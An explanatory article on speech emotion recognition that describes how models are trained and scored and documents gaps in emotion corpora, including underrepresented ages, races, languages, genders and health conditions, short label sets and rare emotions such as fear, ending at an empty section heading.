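# Gaps in speech emotion datasets and the biased recognition models they produce

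## What is speech emotion recognition, and what is it trained on?

Speech emotion recognition is the use of software to assign an emotion, or a score for an emotional quality, to a recording of speech. It belongs to affective computing, the field concerned with machines that detect, interpret or imitate human emotion. Unlike transcription software, which recovers the words a person said, emotion recognition works mainly from how the person said them, including pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and roughness of voice. For nearly all current systems, researchers collect recordings, people attach emotion labels to them, and a model learns to reproduce the labels. Researchers call the labeled recordings a corpus or dataset, and a model is unlikely to learn anything its corpus leaves out.

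### Uses, and what a wrong reading costs

The most often mentioned uses of speech emotion recognition are in call centres, hiring, mental health care, tutoring and voice assistants. How much a mistake matters depends on how the software's label is used.

In call centres, speech emotion recognition is often meant to sort callers. *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a survey of 52 emotional speech corpora, describes a routing method that shortens the wait for callers who sound urgent. If the model scores a frightened caller's voice as neutral, that caller waits while others move ahead.

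*An integrated approach for mental health assessment using emotion analysis and scales* proposes a system that combines speech emotion recognition with facial analysis, questionnaires and a chat with a doctor. Missing a sign of distress could delay treatment. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about men in *EMO-Debias*, a comparison of methods for reducing gender bias, saying that such systems tend to misread men's emotions more often. In education, *MetaEmo* describes a classroom system that uses other signals besides the voice and is trained partly on YouTube videos and scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. If the system mistook a pupil's confusion for calm, the pupil would get no help. All three are research designs, not commercial products.

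Hiring is probably the use where an error is hardest to notice. An applicant whom the software marks as hostile or listless may be rejected without ever learning that a tone score played a part. An error by a voice assistant usually results in an ill-judged reply, but the harm is much greater if the assistant also decides when to offer help in a crisis. More generally, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Emo-bias* that if a system works less well for disabled people, non-native speakers or one gender, those people lose equal access to the services and opportunities that depend on it. European Union law already restricts some of these uses, notably at work and in schools.

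### From a recording to a decision

The steps below use a five-second clip of someone talking on a podcast as an example. They follow *EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark. Several later studies of bias have reused its design.

The software converts the clip to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second, which gives 80,000 numbers, and rescales them. It then feeds them into a speech encoder, a large model that its developers have already trained on a great deal of mostly unlabelled speech, for instance by hiding stretches of audio and having the model predict them. WavLM, a widely used encoder, has 317 million parameters in the version that Wu and colleagues tested. Each layer of the encoder outputs a long series of vectors that describe the clip moment by moment.

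The encoder learns nothing about emotion labels at this stage, because the researchers keep it frozen. Training adjusts only how much each layer counts and the parameters of a small classifier on top. The classifier condenses the series into a single vector and turns that into one probability for each emotion. In symbols, with x for the clip, E for the encoder and C for the classifier:

h = E(x), ŷ = C(h)

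where ŷ is a list of probabilities that add up to one.

A rule then turns the probabilities into a decision. Wu and colleagues count an emotion as present if its probability exceeds 1/K, where K is the number of possible emotions, so with eight emotions the threshold is 0.125. Suppose the classifier gives 0.45 to anger, 0.20 to neutral, 0.15 to sadness and 0.04 to each of the other five. It would output anger, neutral and sadness, while a system that must give one answer would output only anger. Because the model trains on the shares of listeners who chose each emotion, the 0.45 is closer to a forecast of how a panel would vote, and it doesn't measure how angry the speaker is.

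Most of a model's performance comes from its encoder. Performance is usually measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all emotions and counts each equally, however rare it is. An emotion's F1 combines recall (the share of that emotion's recordings that the model finds) with precision (the share of its predictions of that emotion that are right). Across six corpora, Wu and colleagues got an average macro-F1 of 0.19 from a conventional summary of the sound's frequencies and 0.38 from the best encoder. Some teams also retrain the encoder on emotional speech, but scores on everyday speech remain modest. In a 2025 challenge on podcast recordings, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *developing a top tier framework in naturalistic conditions challenge*, beat more than 95% of submissions with a single system whose macro-F1 was just above 0.4. Errors are therefore common for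 speakers of every kind.

### Categories, scores and mixed emotions

The model can only output emotions from its label set, the list of emotions used to label its corpus. Most label sets start from six "basic" emotions that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed as universal (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) and add a neutral category. Categories are easy to understand and score, but they impose sharp boundaries on emotions that overlap. Anger and frustration, for example, both tend to raise pitch and energy, so a model that works from sound has trouble separating them.

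The main alternative is to rate each recording on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to activated, and many corpora add dominance, from weak to strong. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, had at least five people rate every clip from 1 to 7 on each scale and averaged the ratings. A model trained on these labels outputs a number for each scale instead of a list of probabilities. Scales can separate cold anger from hot anger, which share a category but differ greatly in arousal. However, a system that outputs only valence and arousal may not tell fear from anger, because both can be unpleasant and highly activated.

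Either kind of label normally covers a whole clip, as if the emotion stayed constant throughout. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a corpus of more than 70 hours of conversation with emotion scores that change continuously over time.

A further choice is whether a clip may carry more than one emotion. Wu and colleagues give the example of five raters who answer neutral, anger, anger, sadness, sadness. A majority vote produces a tie, and a corpus that insists on one label has none to give. This happens often. In the final release of MSP-Podcast, 48,180 of 267,905 clips, or 18%, have no agreed category. The other course is to keep the votes as proportions:

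(neutral, anger, sadness, happiness) = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.0)

With four emotions the threshold is 0.25, so anger and sadness both count as correct and neutral does not. Lin, Chou and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that people often convey several emotions at once, such as anger and sarcasm. Allowing several correct labels also preserves disagreement that a single label would erase, though it cannot show whether the raters heard a mixture of emotions or each heard a different one.

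### Acted and naturalistic speech

Where the speech comes from matters as much as how people label it. In an acted corpus, performers portray emotions on request. In a naturalistic corpus, researchers cut clips from speech that nobody produced for the dataset. *Review and Comparative Analysis* puts the share of acted corpora at more than 60%. A handful of corpora recur throughout research on bias:

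| Corpus | Language | Source | Size | Speakers | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | English | Actors, 12 fixed sentences | 7,442 clips, about 5 hours | 91 | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, neutral |
| RAVDESS | English | Actors, 2 fixed sentences | 1,440 audio clips of speech | 24 | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, calm, neutral |
| IEMOCAP | English | Actors, scripted and improvised dialogue | 10,039 turns, about 12 hours | 10 | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, frustration, excitement, neutral |
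| MSP-Podcast 1.12 | English | Podcasts | About 324 hours | 3,513 | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, contempt, neutral |
| BIIC-Podcast | Taiwanese Mandarin | Podcasts | 70,000 clips, about 147 hours | Unknown | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, contempt, neutral |

Using actors lets researchers control what is said. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) hired 24 professional actors in Toronto, aged 21 to 33, and had each of them speak the same two bland sentences, one of which is "Kids are talking by the door". Since the words never change, any difference between the angry version and the sad one must lie in the delivery. The full collection has 7,356 files, a figure often given as its size, but most of these are song or video; *Stacked convolutional neural network for emotion recognition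 using multi feature speech analysis* reports 1,440 audio speech files. CREMA-D is similar but has a broader cast. For *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, Cao, Cooper and colleagues recorded 48 men and 43 women aged 20 to 74, from several ethnic groups.

Acted recordings of isolated sentences are less realistic because performers tend to exaggerate and the sentences lack the conversation that would normally give rise to the feeling. To reduce these problems, *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) paired a man and a woman in each of five sessions to perform scenes from plays and improvise situations, such as a customer losing patience after half an hour on the phone with a machine. The emotions arise in dialogue, but the speakers are still actors, and there are only ten of them.

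Even so, acted speech is still used in sensitive applications. The speech data listed for the proposed mental health system described above comes from four corpora, all acted: CREMA-D, RAVDESS, a set with two actresses and a set with four male performers.

Naturalistic speech is difficult to use because most of it is not very emotional. To build MSP-Podcast, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues gathered 6,007 podcasts with licences that permit sharing. Software cut them into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and discarded any with music, heavy noise or overlapping voices. That left millions of clips, mostly neutral. Existing emotion models then ranked the clips, and people labelled those that seemed likely to be emotional. About 30% of clips in the final corpus are neutral, compared with 46% in a test portion for which the team skipped the ranking.

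Several of the ranking models were trained on CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so ways of expressing anger that those models miss are less likely to enter the new corpus. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues used more than 48 selection criteria from different models to reduce this bias. The term "naturalistic" also needs qualifying, because podcast guests know they have an audience and the filters remove the noise and interruptions found in a call centre or classroom. The pool is also limited to people who appear on podcasts, which excludes many speakers.

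A partner group at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan built BIIC-Podcast using the same protocol as MSP-Podcast. Both datasets use the same eight emotions, which allows a fairly direct comparison between English and Mandarin. MSP-Podcast grew through a series of releases, from version 1.0 in 2017 to version 2.0 in 2025, which has 409 hours of speech from 3,641 speakers. Studies use whichever version was current, so their figures are not always comparable.

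Scores differ a great deal from corpus to corpus. With WavLM as the encoder, Wu and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.67 on CREMA-D and 0.35 on MSP-Podcast. Part of this gap surely reflects the difference between acted and real emotion, but CREMA-D also has fewer emotions to choose from and only twelve sentences. The score on IEMOCAP, which also uses actors but has a longer label set, was 0.34. A good result on CREMA-D is therefore weak evidence about how a system will handle ordinary conversation.

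### What the label records

In most of the corpora above, the label records the emotion listeners perceived, which can differ from what the speaker felt.

Six IEMOCAP actors labelled their own improvised turns, which provides a rare direct check on the outside raters' labels. The actors matched the majority label 60% of the time on average (range 44% to 79%), while the outside raters matched it 79% of the time. The comparison favours the outside raters, whose own votes produced the majority label, and the actors knew how the scenes had been designed. Even so, one actress disagreed with the majority label on more than half of her turns. The actors were also describing performances rather than real feelings, so the experiment is better evidence about the gap between expression and perception than about emotion itself.

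Older corpora often used a different rule, labeling each recording with the emotion the actor had been asked to portray. According to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, listeners who had only the audio of CREMA-D identified the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. Guessing among six options would give about 17%, so the voices do carry information. Still, a model trained on intended emotions has to predict labels that human listeners usually get wrong, whereas training on listeners' votes teaches it to imitate the listeners. Studies that name the same corpus may have used either kind of label. Wu and colleagues use the votes of people who heard the voice alone. IEMOCAP's raters watched video and knew what had come before in the conversation, so some of its labels depend on facial expressions that no audio model receives.

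The distinction changes what accuracy means. If a severely depressed person speaks in a flat voice and the annotators choose "neutral", a model that outputs "neutral" is counted as correct. That may be good enough for a call centre that wants to know how its customers come across, but a clinician needs to know how the person feels. A few corpora collect both kinds of label. MuSE, described in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development and Evaluation* (2023), has recordings of 28 University of Michigan students during and after their final exams, with both the students' own reports of emotion and stress and the judgements of outside annotators.

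## Which speakers are missing from the datasets?

Much of the speech in emotion corpora comes from students and young professional actors. Very little comes from children, people over 65, Black and Latino speakers, people with speech or health conditions, and speakers of most of the world's languages.

The largest count of who takes part in emotion datasets comes from Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*. They found 130 datasets released between 1996 and 2020 and searched the accompanying publications for the participants' gender, age and racial or ethnic background. Of these datasets, 55 are purely audio, 48 are purely visual, and 27 combine the two. Apart from a separate tally of languages, the review pools all three kinds, so most of its figures don't show whether speech datasets alone are more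 or less representative.

### Sex, age and race

Men and women were balanced on the whole across the 94 datasets whose makers published the numbers of each. Saakyan and colleagues calculated the share of men in each dataset and found no sign that the median differed from one half. But not every dataset is balanced. A model trained only on the dataset with two actresses, mentioned earlier, would have no examples of men's speech.

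Age is much more lopsided. Only 49 datasets gave an age range, which on average ran from about 20 to 45. Saakyan and colleagues divided life into five stages and counted a dataset toward every stage its range touched. Adults between 20 and 40 were covered most often, and children under 12 and people over 65 least often. But a corpus with speakers aged 19 to 48 counts as covering youths even if it has only one 19-year-old, so the real shortage of young and old speakers is probably worse than these counts suggest.

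A smaller review by Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, had similar findings. It covers 26 datasets recorded in laboratories, with 1,121 people in total. Where the makers gave a mean age, it was between 20 and 30 in all but one dataset, and people over 50 were rare. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga suspect that research groups recruit their own students. Only two of the 26 datasets consist of speech alone, so the review adds little about voices in particular.

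Some speech corpora do better on age. *The EU-Emotion Voice Database* includes 18 actors recruited in each of Britain, Sweden and Israel, with ages from about 10 to about 70 in every country. That age range is unusually wide, but it spreads 54 people over six decades and three languages. A model trained on the Swedish part would learn from very few children or pensioners.

Race and ethnicity are the least documented characteristics and the most unevenly represented. Only 53 of the 130 datasets came with any information on them, and some of it was as vague as "mostly Caucasian". Among the datasets with usable figures, White people appeared in 33 and made up an average of 81% of participants in those. Asian people appeared in 31, with an average share of 63%. Black and Latino people appeared in only eight, always as a minority, with average shares of 9% and 7%.

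These figures are averages over datasets, so a corpus of ten people counts as much as one of a thousand. Each group's average also leaves out the datasets in which that group didn't appear. The share of Asian participants varies widely between datasets (the standard deviation is 39 percentage points), probably because some datasets recorded in Asia have only Asian participants while many Western ones have a few. A model trained on this mixture has little chance to learn how Asian people who live in Europe or America express emotion.

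Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found that racial diversity had received serious attention mainly in datasets of facial expressions, where skin colour and features are visible. Datasets of other kinds were less diverse, and their makers often didn't mention race. If the same is true of the 130 datasets, the pooled figures make speech corpora look more varied than they are.

An audio recording doesn't show a speaker's skin, so race can affect a speech model only through accent, dialect, voice quality or habits of expression. RAVDESS, the Toronto corpus of 24 actors, shows why counting speakers by race can mislead. Livingstone and Russo report that 20 of the actors identified as Caucasian, two as East Asian and two as mixed. But all 24 had to have English as their first language and speak with a neutral North American accent. The other four actors therefore add some variety to the videos but perhaps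 very little to the audio.

### Languages and accents

In the 130-dataset review, only the language tally covers speech alone. Of the 60 languages reported for speech datasets, counting repeats, 42 were Indo-European and 11 were Mandarin or another form of Chinese. Only two were from the Semitic family, which includes Arabic and Amharic. The published breakdown lists no language from the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba.

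"Indo-European" covers Persian, Hindi and Bangla as well as English and Spanish, and the imbalance within the family is also large. *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition* ranks English first, with German, French, Italian and Mandarin far behind, both in the number of corpora and in a quality score that combines numbers of speakers and emotions, citations and recency. Citations per year make up 61% of that score, so it largely measures popularity among researchers.

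Within a language, corpus makers often favour one way of speaking it. RAVDESS required a neutral accent. CHEAVD is a Mandarin corpus cut from films and television, and its makers looked for speech with minimal accents. This is understandable because a uniform accent removes one source of variation from an experiment about emotion. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias across speech software, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) connect such choices to a wider social norm that treats prestigious varieties of a language as the correct ones. Training on corpora that favour those varieties builds the norm into the software.

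Exceptions include ASED, the first emotional speech corpus in Amharic, which has speakers of four dialects, and a small corpus of eight people from northern India speaking English. Neither is large enough to show how much emotional expression varies within a dialect.

### Counting CREMA-D's actors

Studies of bias often use CREMA-D, partly because it has better demographic records than most corpora. Cao and colleagues published each actor's age, sex, race and ethnicity. The 91 actors seem varied by the standards of the field, but some combinations of these categories include few actors.

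Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, sort the actors into three age groups (20 to 35, 36 to 49, and 50 to 75) and three races (Caucasian, African American and Asian). With two sexes, the number of combinations is

2 sexes × 3 age groups × 3 races = 18

and 91 actors spread evenly over them would give

91 ÷ 18 ≈ 5 actors per combination.

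The actors are surely spread less evenly than that. Their mean age is 36, well below the middle of the range, so the combinations that include people over 50 probably have fewer than five actors, and those with younger people have more. CREMA-D also records whether an actor is Hispanic separately from race. Including this doubles the number of combinations to 36 and halves the average to about two and a half actors.

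Each actor contributed about 82 clips, or roughly 14 for each of the six emotions. Five actors from one group, such as middle-aged African American women, would supply about 410 clips but only five voices. If one of the five happens to act anger quietly, a fifth of the group's angry clips will be quiet, and recording more clips from the same five people wouldn't fix that.

Testing makes the problem worse. Researchers commonly divide CREMA-D into five parts and test on each in turn. All of an actor's clips should stay in the same part, so that a model can't score well by recognising individual voices. Each part then has about 18 actors, an average of one for each combination of age, race and sex. A score for older Asian men may therefore depend on one man, or there may be nobody to test.

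Researchers work around this by merging groups or by looking at one characteristic at a time. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) studies how several characteristics jointly relate to a model's errors, and reduces each one to two categories: male or female, Caucasian or not, Hispanic or not, and aged 20 to 35 or over 35. The 16 resulting combinations still average fewer than six actors each. Merging also puts African American and Asian actors in the same category, and a 36-year-old in the same category as a 74-year-old. If a model did badly on one half of a merged category and well on the other, the two results could cancel out.

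The same exercise on RAVDESS leaves most of the grid empty. All 24 actors are between 21 and 33, which rules out 12 of the 18 combinations. No actor identified as solely Black, which rules out two more. That leaves at most four combinations with any actors, not counting the two of mixed background, who don't fit any single category.

A corpus can have similar numbers of men and women overall and still be badly unbalanced within a racial or age group. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) introduces a dataset of 593 speakers, 321 women and 272 men, for testing transcription software. But men contribute many more of the recordings in the Black or African American group, and women many more in the Asian group, so comparing those two groups would partly mean comparing men with women.

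### Why missing records are a gap of their own

The size of some gaps is unknown because not every dataset documents its speakers' age or race. Of the 130 datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, 77 had no information on race or ethnicity. Eight datasets, or 6%, are known to include Black participants. If all 77 undocumented datasets also included some, the share would be 65%. The true share is very probably near the bottom of that range, but the publications don't contain enough information to confirm this.

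Saakyan and colleagues point out that dataset makers document speakers' age and race least, even though the datasets are most skewed on these characteristics. Gender, which is roughly balanced, is documented best. Even less information is available about the annotators who supply the labels than about the speakers.

Without records of speakers' demographics, nobody can test whether a model works equally well for different groups. *CO-VADA* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias, could compare results by gender, age and race on CREMA-D, but only by gender on MSP-Podcast and MSP-IMPROV, a corpus of acted and improvised conversations. Some MSP-Podcast clips lack even a gender label, and Lin and colleagues had to exclude them from the test data in *EMO-Debias*.

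So the corpus with thousands of speakers and everyday speech supports fewer checks than the one with 91 actors and twelve sentences. Laboratory researchers can ask participants for their demographic details, but researchers who collect speech from the web usually have only the recordings. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga left web-collected datasets out of their review because those datasets came with no demographic information to analyse. They acknowledge that such data probably includes a wider range of people, but nobody can confirm this or correct the balance if it is poor.

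Software can guess missing records. Lin, Chou and Lee ran a gender detection model on CREMA-D and found that it matched the recorded label 94.4% of the time. That is accurate enough for some purposes, but they could measure the accuracy only because CREMA-D has gender labels. On a corpus without them, the detector's mistakes would go unnoticed, and they may well be concentrated among people with unusual voices.

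Researchers can keep good records of speakers, at least when they build a corpus for the purpose. The transcription dataset mentioned above lists an age band, a gender and one of seven ethnic groups for every speaker. The counts show gaps, including only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, 22 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, and nobody over 65, so anyone using the dataset knows not to draw conclusions about those groups.

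### Two genders

In the 130-dataset review, all 94 datasets with figures on gender used two categories. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found the same in the datasets they reviewed and note that this leaves out intersex and transgender people. Some transgender speakers have no doubt taken part in these recordings, but the records don't identify them, so the overall balance between men and women can't be used to judge how well the corpora cover transgender speakers.

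Datasets that include speakers listed as neither women nor men have very few of them. Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus that volunteers recorded on their own devices, has 299 women, 131 men and one person listed as "other". One speaker is too few to test how well a model recognizes emotion in that group.

Researchers also describe the two categories inconsistently. Ogunnubi and colleagues call CREMA-D's male and female labels sex, while Lin, Chou and Lee call them gender. The difference matters for speech because the size of the larynx and vocal tract affects pitch and resonance, while much of how men and women express anger or sadness is learned. If a model does worse on one group, researchers can't use a single label to separate the effects of anatomy from those of speaking style.

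### Speech and health conditions

People whose health affects their voice are almost absent from the datasets. The great majority of the publications that Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga read do not mention participants with physical or mental health conditions, and the few that mention health mostly state that all participants were healthy. *The EU-Emotion Voice Database* covers a range of ages but also includes only "healthy actors".

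The omission matters because several conditions change the features that the software relies on. Parkinson's disease alters the melody and rhythm of speech. People with depression or schizophrenia often show less emotion, although they may feel it just as strongly. A model trained only on healthy speakers has no examples showing that a flat voice can have different causes.

In some cases researchers have deliberately excluded people. For DEMoS, an Italian corpus, researchers used music, film scenes and memories to induce moods in 68 speakers, mostly engineering students. They excluded the recordings of participants who did poorly on a test of emotional awareness, because they wanted clear examples of each emotion. Another team, collecting a dataset of brain recordings, excluded introverts and people with unstable moods because it had noticed that its equipment picked up their signals less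 well. These choices make the data cleaner by removing people whose emotions are likely to be hard to recognize. Scores on such a corpus will therefore look better than a model's performance on the wider public.

Dataset builders can also exclude speakers unintentionally. Software that divides a conversation into turns relies on typical pause lengths. According to Lin and colleagues, it may cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, and it tends to merge or drop children's voices. Speakers who stammer or hesitate could therefore easily lose more of their speech than others when software cuts up podcasts for a corpus such as MSP-Podcast, though this is an inference from how the tools work, not a measured result.

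SUSAS, a 1997 American corpus of speech under stress, is a partial exception because it includes some recordings from psychiatric settings that reflect depression, fear and anxiety. Its other parts cover noisy cockpits, roller coasters and helicopter missions, and the whole corpus has only a few dozen speakers.

### Have newer corpora changed the picture?

Recent corpora cover more languages and somewhat more speakers, but the range of ages has hardly changed. The table shows some of these corpora from *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition*.

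| Corpus | Year | Language | Women | Men | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAVED | 2019 | Arabic | 16 | 45 | 18–23 |
| DEMoS | 2020 | Italian | 23 | 45 | Average about 24 |
| SUBESCO | 2021 | Bangla | 10 | 10 | 21–35 |
| ASED | 2023 | Amharic | 25 | 40 | 20–40 |
| EmoMatchSpanishDB | 2023 | Spanish | 20 | 30 | Average about 34 |
| MNITJ-SEHSD | 2023 | Hindi | 5 | 5 | 21–27 |
| nEMO | 2024 | Polish | 4 | 5 | 20–30 |
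| Emozionalmente | 2025 | Italian | 299 | 131 | Average about 31 |

None of the corpora with a published age range includes a speaker over 40. The corpora in newly covered languages, such as Amharic and Hindi, therefore lack elderly speakers, just as earlier datasets did.

Individual datasets are also less balanced between men and women than the 130-dataset average suggests. Men make up 74% of the speakers in BAVED and 62% in ASED, while women make up 69% in Emozionalmente. These imbalances cancel out across the field, but they still matter for a system built for one language, such as an Amharic system trained on ASED.

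*Sender Context in Contemporary Emotion Recognition Systems and Databases* (Vasilev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines what the makers of recent emotion datasets record about the people in them. Vasilev found four qualifying datasets in papers published since 2019. None of the datasets that reported culture covered more than one culture, and the widest age range was 21 to 40. One consists of young Korean adults and another of young Polish university students. The sample is small, and the search missed speech-only corpora because it required both audio and video, but the results fit the pattern in the table.

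The large podcast corpora have changed speaker coverage the most. MSP-Podcast has about forty times as many speakers as CREMA-D and very likely includes accents and ages that no acted corpus has, but this is difficult to confirm without records of speakers' age and race.

The value of the newer corpora also depends on whether researchers use them. *Review and Comparative Analysis* looked at studies from early 2024 and found that four acted corpora still dominated: IEMOCAP, CREMA-D, RAVDESS and EMO-DB, a German set with ten actors. MSP-Podcast was appearing more often, while corpora in less common languages appeared only occasionally. The four leading corpora have 135 speakers in total, 65 women and 70 men.

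## Which emotions are missing from the datasets?

Most speech emotion corpora let annotators choose from six to nine emotions, which rarely include embarrassment, relief, confusion or boredom. Fear and disgust are nearly always included, but they are so rare in natural speech that models have few examples to learn from. Researchers often narrow the range further by hiring actors to portray one clear emotion at a time or by discarding recordings on which annotators disagreed.

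### Short label sets

The main corpora share six labels and differ only in what they add, such as calm, frustration or contempt. Pooling corpora doesn't widen the range much. *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of 32 corpora in 14 languages that has at most eight emotions. One of the newest large datasets, *AffectSpeech* (2026), has 253,799 English recordings and nine emotions. It also includes written descriptions of each recording's emotion, tone and intensity, which a language model and human annotators produced together.

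Psychologists have proposed much finer schemes. In 2017 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner distinguished 27 categories, including awe, nostalgia, awkwardness and relief. Only about six of them have a direct match in MSP-Podcast's main label set. But they based these categories on what people reported feeling while watching short videos, which doesn't show that a listener could hear all 27 in a voice. A later study by Cowen and others mapped 24 emotions in brief vocalizations, but emotions may be easier to tell apart in these than in ordinary sentences.

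Corpora built for a particular use often need labels that general ones lack. SympaFly, a German project's recordings of people booking flights through an automated phone system, has labels for callers who sound helpless, touchy, ironic or panicked, according to *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition*. If a call centre buys a model trained on the usual six or eight emotions, the model has to classify a helpless caller as one of those.

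MSP-Podcast collects finer labels. Besides choosing one main emotion, annotators can tick any number from a second list, which includes frustration, concern, disappointment and confusion. Wu and colleagues report that this list has 17 options. Researchers seldom use these labels, partly because annotators agree on them even less often than on the main emotion.

Two recent datasets cover far more emotions, with 40 each. For *EmoNet-Voice*, Schuhmann and colleagues used a speech generator to perform the emotions in four languages. People with psychology degrees then rated whether a named emotion was absent, weak or strong in each of 12,600 clips. Synthetic voices let the team include shame and sexual desire, which would be hard to record ethically from real people. They compared the experts' ratings with the scores of seven models, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and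 0 is none. The average correlation was 0.62 for teasing, 0.54 for anger and 0.41 for fear, but only 0.15 for contentment and 0.12 for concentration.

Quiet states probably affect the voice less. Schuhmann and colleagues also suggest that models fail on emotions people disagree about, but this explanation is uncertain because their paper calls expert agreement on concentration strong in one passage and poor in another. The generator was also prompted to express each emotion strongly, which should make the emotions easier to recognize than in real speech.

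The second dataset uses real recordings from the web. In *VoiceNet*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) asked three psychology experts whether an emotion was present in a clip, for 7,988 pairings of emotion and clip. Their best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of "present" and "absent" cases that a model gets right, so guessing gives 0.50. The 0.70 is somewhat inflated because they set each emotion's cut-off on the same labels they used for scoring. Even so, the model can clearly detect these finer emotions to some extent in natural speech, while seven general audio models scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

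### Rare emotions

A dataset can include an emotion in its label set but have almost no recordings of it. The table counts the MSP-Podcast test recordings that Lin and colleagues used in *EMO-Debias*.

| Emotion | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13,772 | 40.7% |
| Happiness | 10,517 | 31.0% |
| Anger | 5,161 | 15.2% |
| Sadness | 2,374 | 7.0% |
| Surprise | 900 | 2.7% |
| Contempt | 554 | 1.6% |
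| Disgust | 319 | 0.9% |
| Fear | 276 | 0.8% |
| Total | 33,873 | |

Neutral and happiness make up 72% of the total. Fear is probably even rarer in unselected podcasts, because software was used to search for emotional clips for MSP-Podcast. The test set also includes only recordings for which more than half of the annotators chose the same emotion, which may have removed a lot of fear and disgust.

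With numbers like these, plain accuracy says little about rare emotions. Suppose a model never outputs fear or disgust. Its accuracy could still be as high as

(33,873 − 276 − 319) ÷ 33,873 ≈ 98%.

Macro-F1 would reveal the problem, because the model would score zero on two of the eight emotions, so its average could not exceed 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

The training data has the same imbalance. In the 2025 challenge on podcast speech, Feng and colleagues had 29,243 neutral recordings to train on, 26 times as many as the 1,120 of fear. They tracked the four rarer emotions separately using average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks recordings of an emotion above other recordings (1 is perfect). The score stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 with every approach they tried. Their best combination of systems classified 57% of the development recordings correctly but had a macro-F1 of 0.43,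 which suggests that the common emotions account for much of the accuracy.

The same combination scored just above 0.41 on the challenge's final test set, which has 400 recordings of each emotion. The winner of the previous challenge scored about 0.35, so systems are improving, though from a low level.

Scarcity isn't the only reason models do badly on fear. In *EmoNet-Voice*, the generator could produce as much fearful speech as the researchers wanted, yet the models still matched the experts less closely on fear than on anger. More recordings of fear would probably help, but models might still do worse on fear than on anger.

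### What acting leaves out

Acted corpora can include emotions that are rare in natural recordings because actors are asked to perform them. CREMA-D's actors portrayed fear about as often as anger, a balance that is unlikely in a collection of podcasts. But an actor told to sound angry will not usually produce the mild irritation of someone on hold, or anger mixed with embarrassment. Mild emotion is also harder to label and recognize, according to *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition*.

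Asking actors for an emotion also doesn't guarantee that listeners will hear it. In one of CREMA-D's five test parts, Lin and colleagues report 899 clips in which most listeners agreed on an emotion from the voice alone. Of these, 513 (57%) were neutral, while only 50 were happy and 42 sad. The actors were asked for each emotion about equally often, so many of their portrayals either sounded neutral or split the listeners. Researchers who train on listeners' votes therefore have far fewer clear examples of emotions other than neutral than the design of the corpus suggests.

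*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, a doctoral dissertation, also reports a drop in scores from acted to natural speech, as Wu and colleagues did. On recordings with a majority label, Chou (2024) got a macro-F1 of 0.59 on CREMA-D, which is acted, and 0.21 on MSP-Podcast, which is natural speech. But the score was also low, at 0.27, on IEMOCAP with its longer label set.

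Other differences between corpora also complicate the comparison. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faked emotional speech, compares MSP-Podcast with an acted corpus in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences in a studio. The two differ in script, recording conditions and range of speakers as well as in how real the emotion is, so a drop in score between them can't be attributed to acting alone.

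A better test is to train a model on one kind of speech and try it on the other. Chou trained models on MSP-Podcast and tested them on the acted MSP-IMPROV, which has four emotions. Macro-F1 on recordings with a majority label was about 0.45, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 for models trained on MSP-IMPROV. This experiment doesn't cover training on acted speech and testing on natural speech, which matters more for products trained on actors.

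### Keeping only four emotions

Many studies leave out rare emotions. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), a study of gender bias in English and Mandarin, uses only the neutral, happy, angry and sad recordings in MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports results for six emotions and omits fear and disgust.

Researchers who use IEMOCAP usually merge excitement with happiness and then keep only four emotions. In one of Chou's experiments, doing this and dropping turns without an agreed label left 5,531 of 10,039 turns.

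The same cut would remove only 2,049 recordings, or 6%, from the *EMO-Debias* test set, but a user would then learn nothing about how the model handles half of the emotions. Lin and colleagues criticize earlier work on gender bias for such cuts, arguing that they can skew the evaluation and limit what researchers can claim for their methods.

### Discarding disagreements

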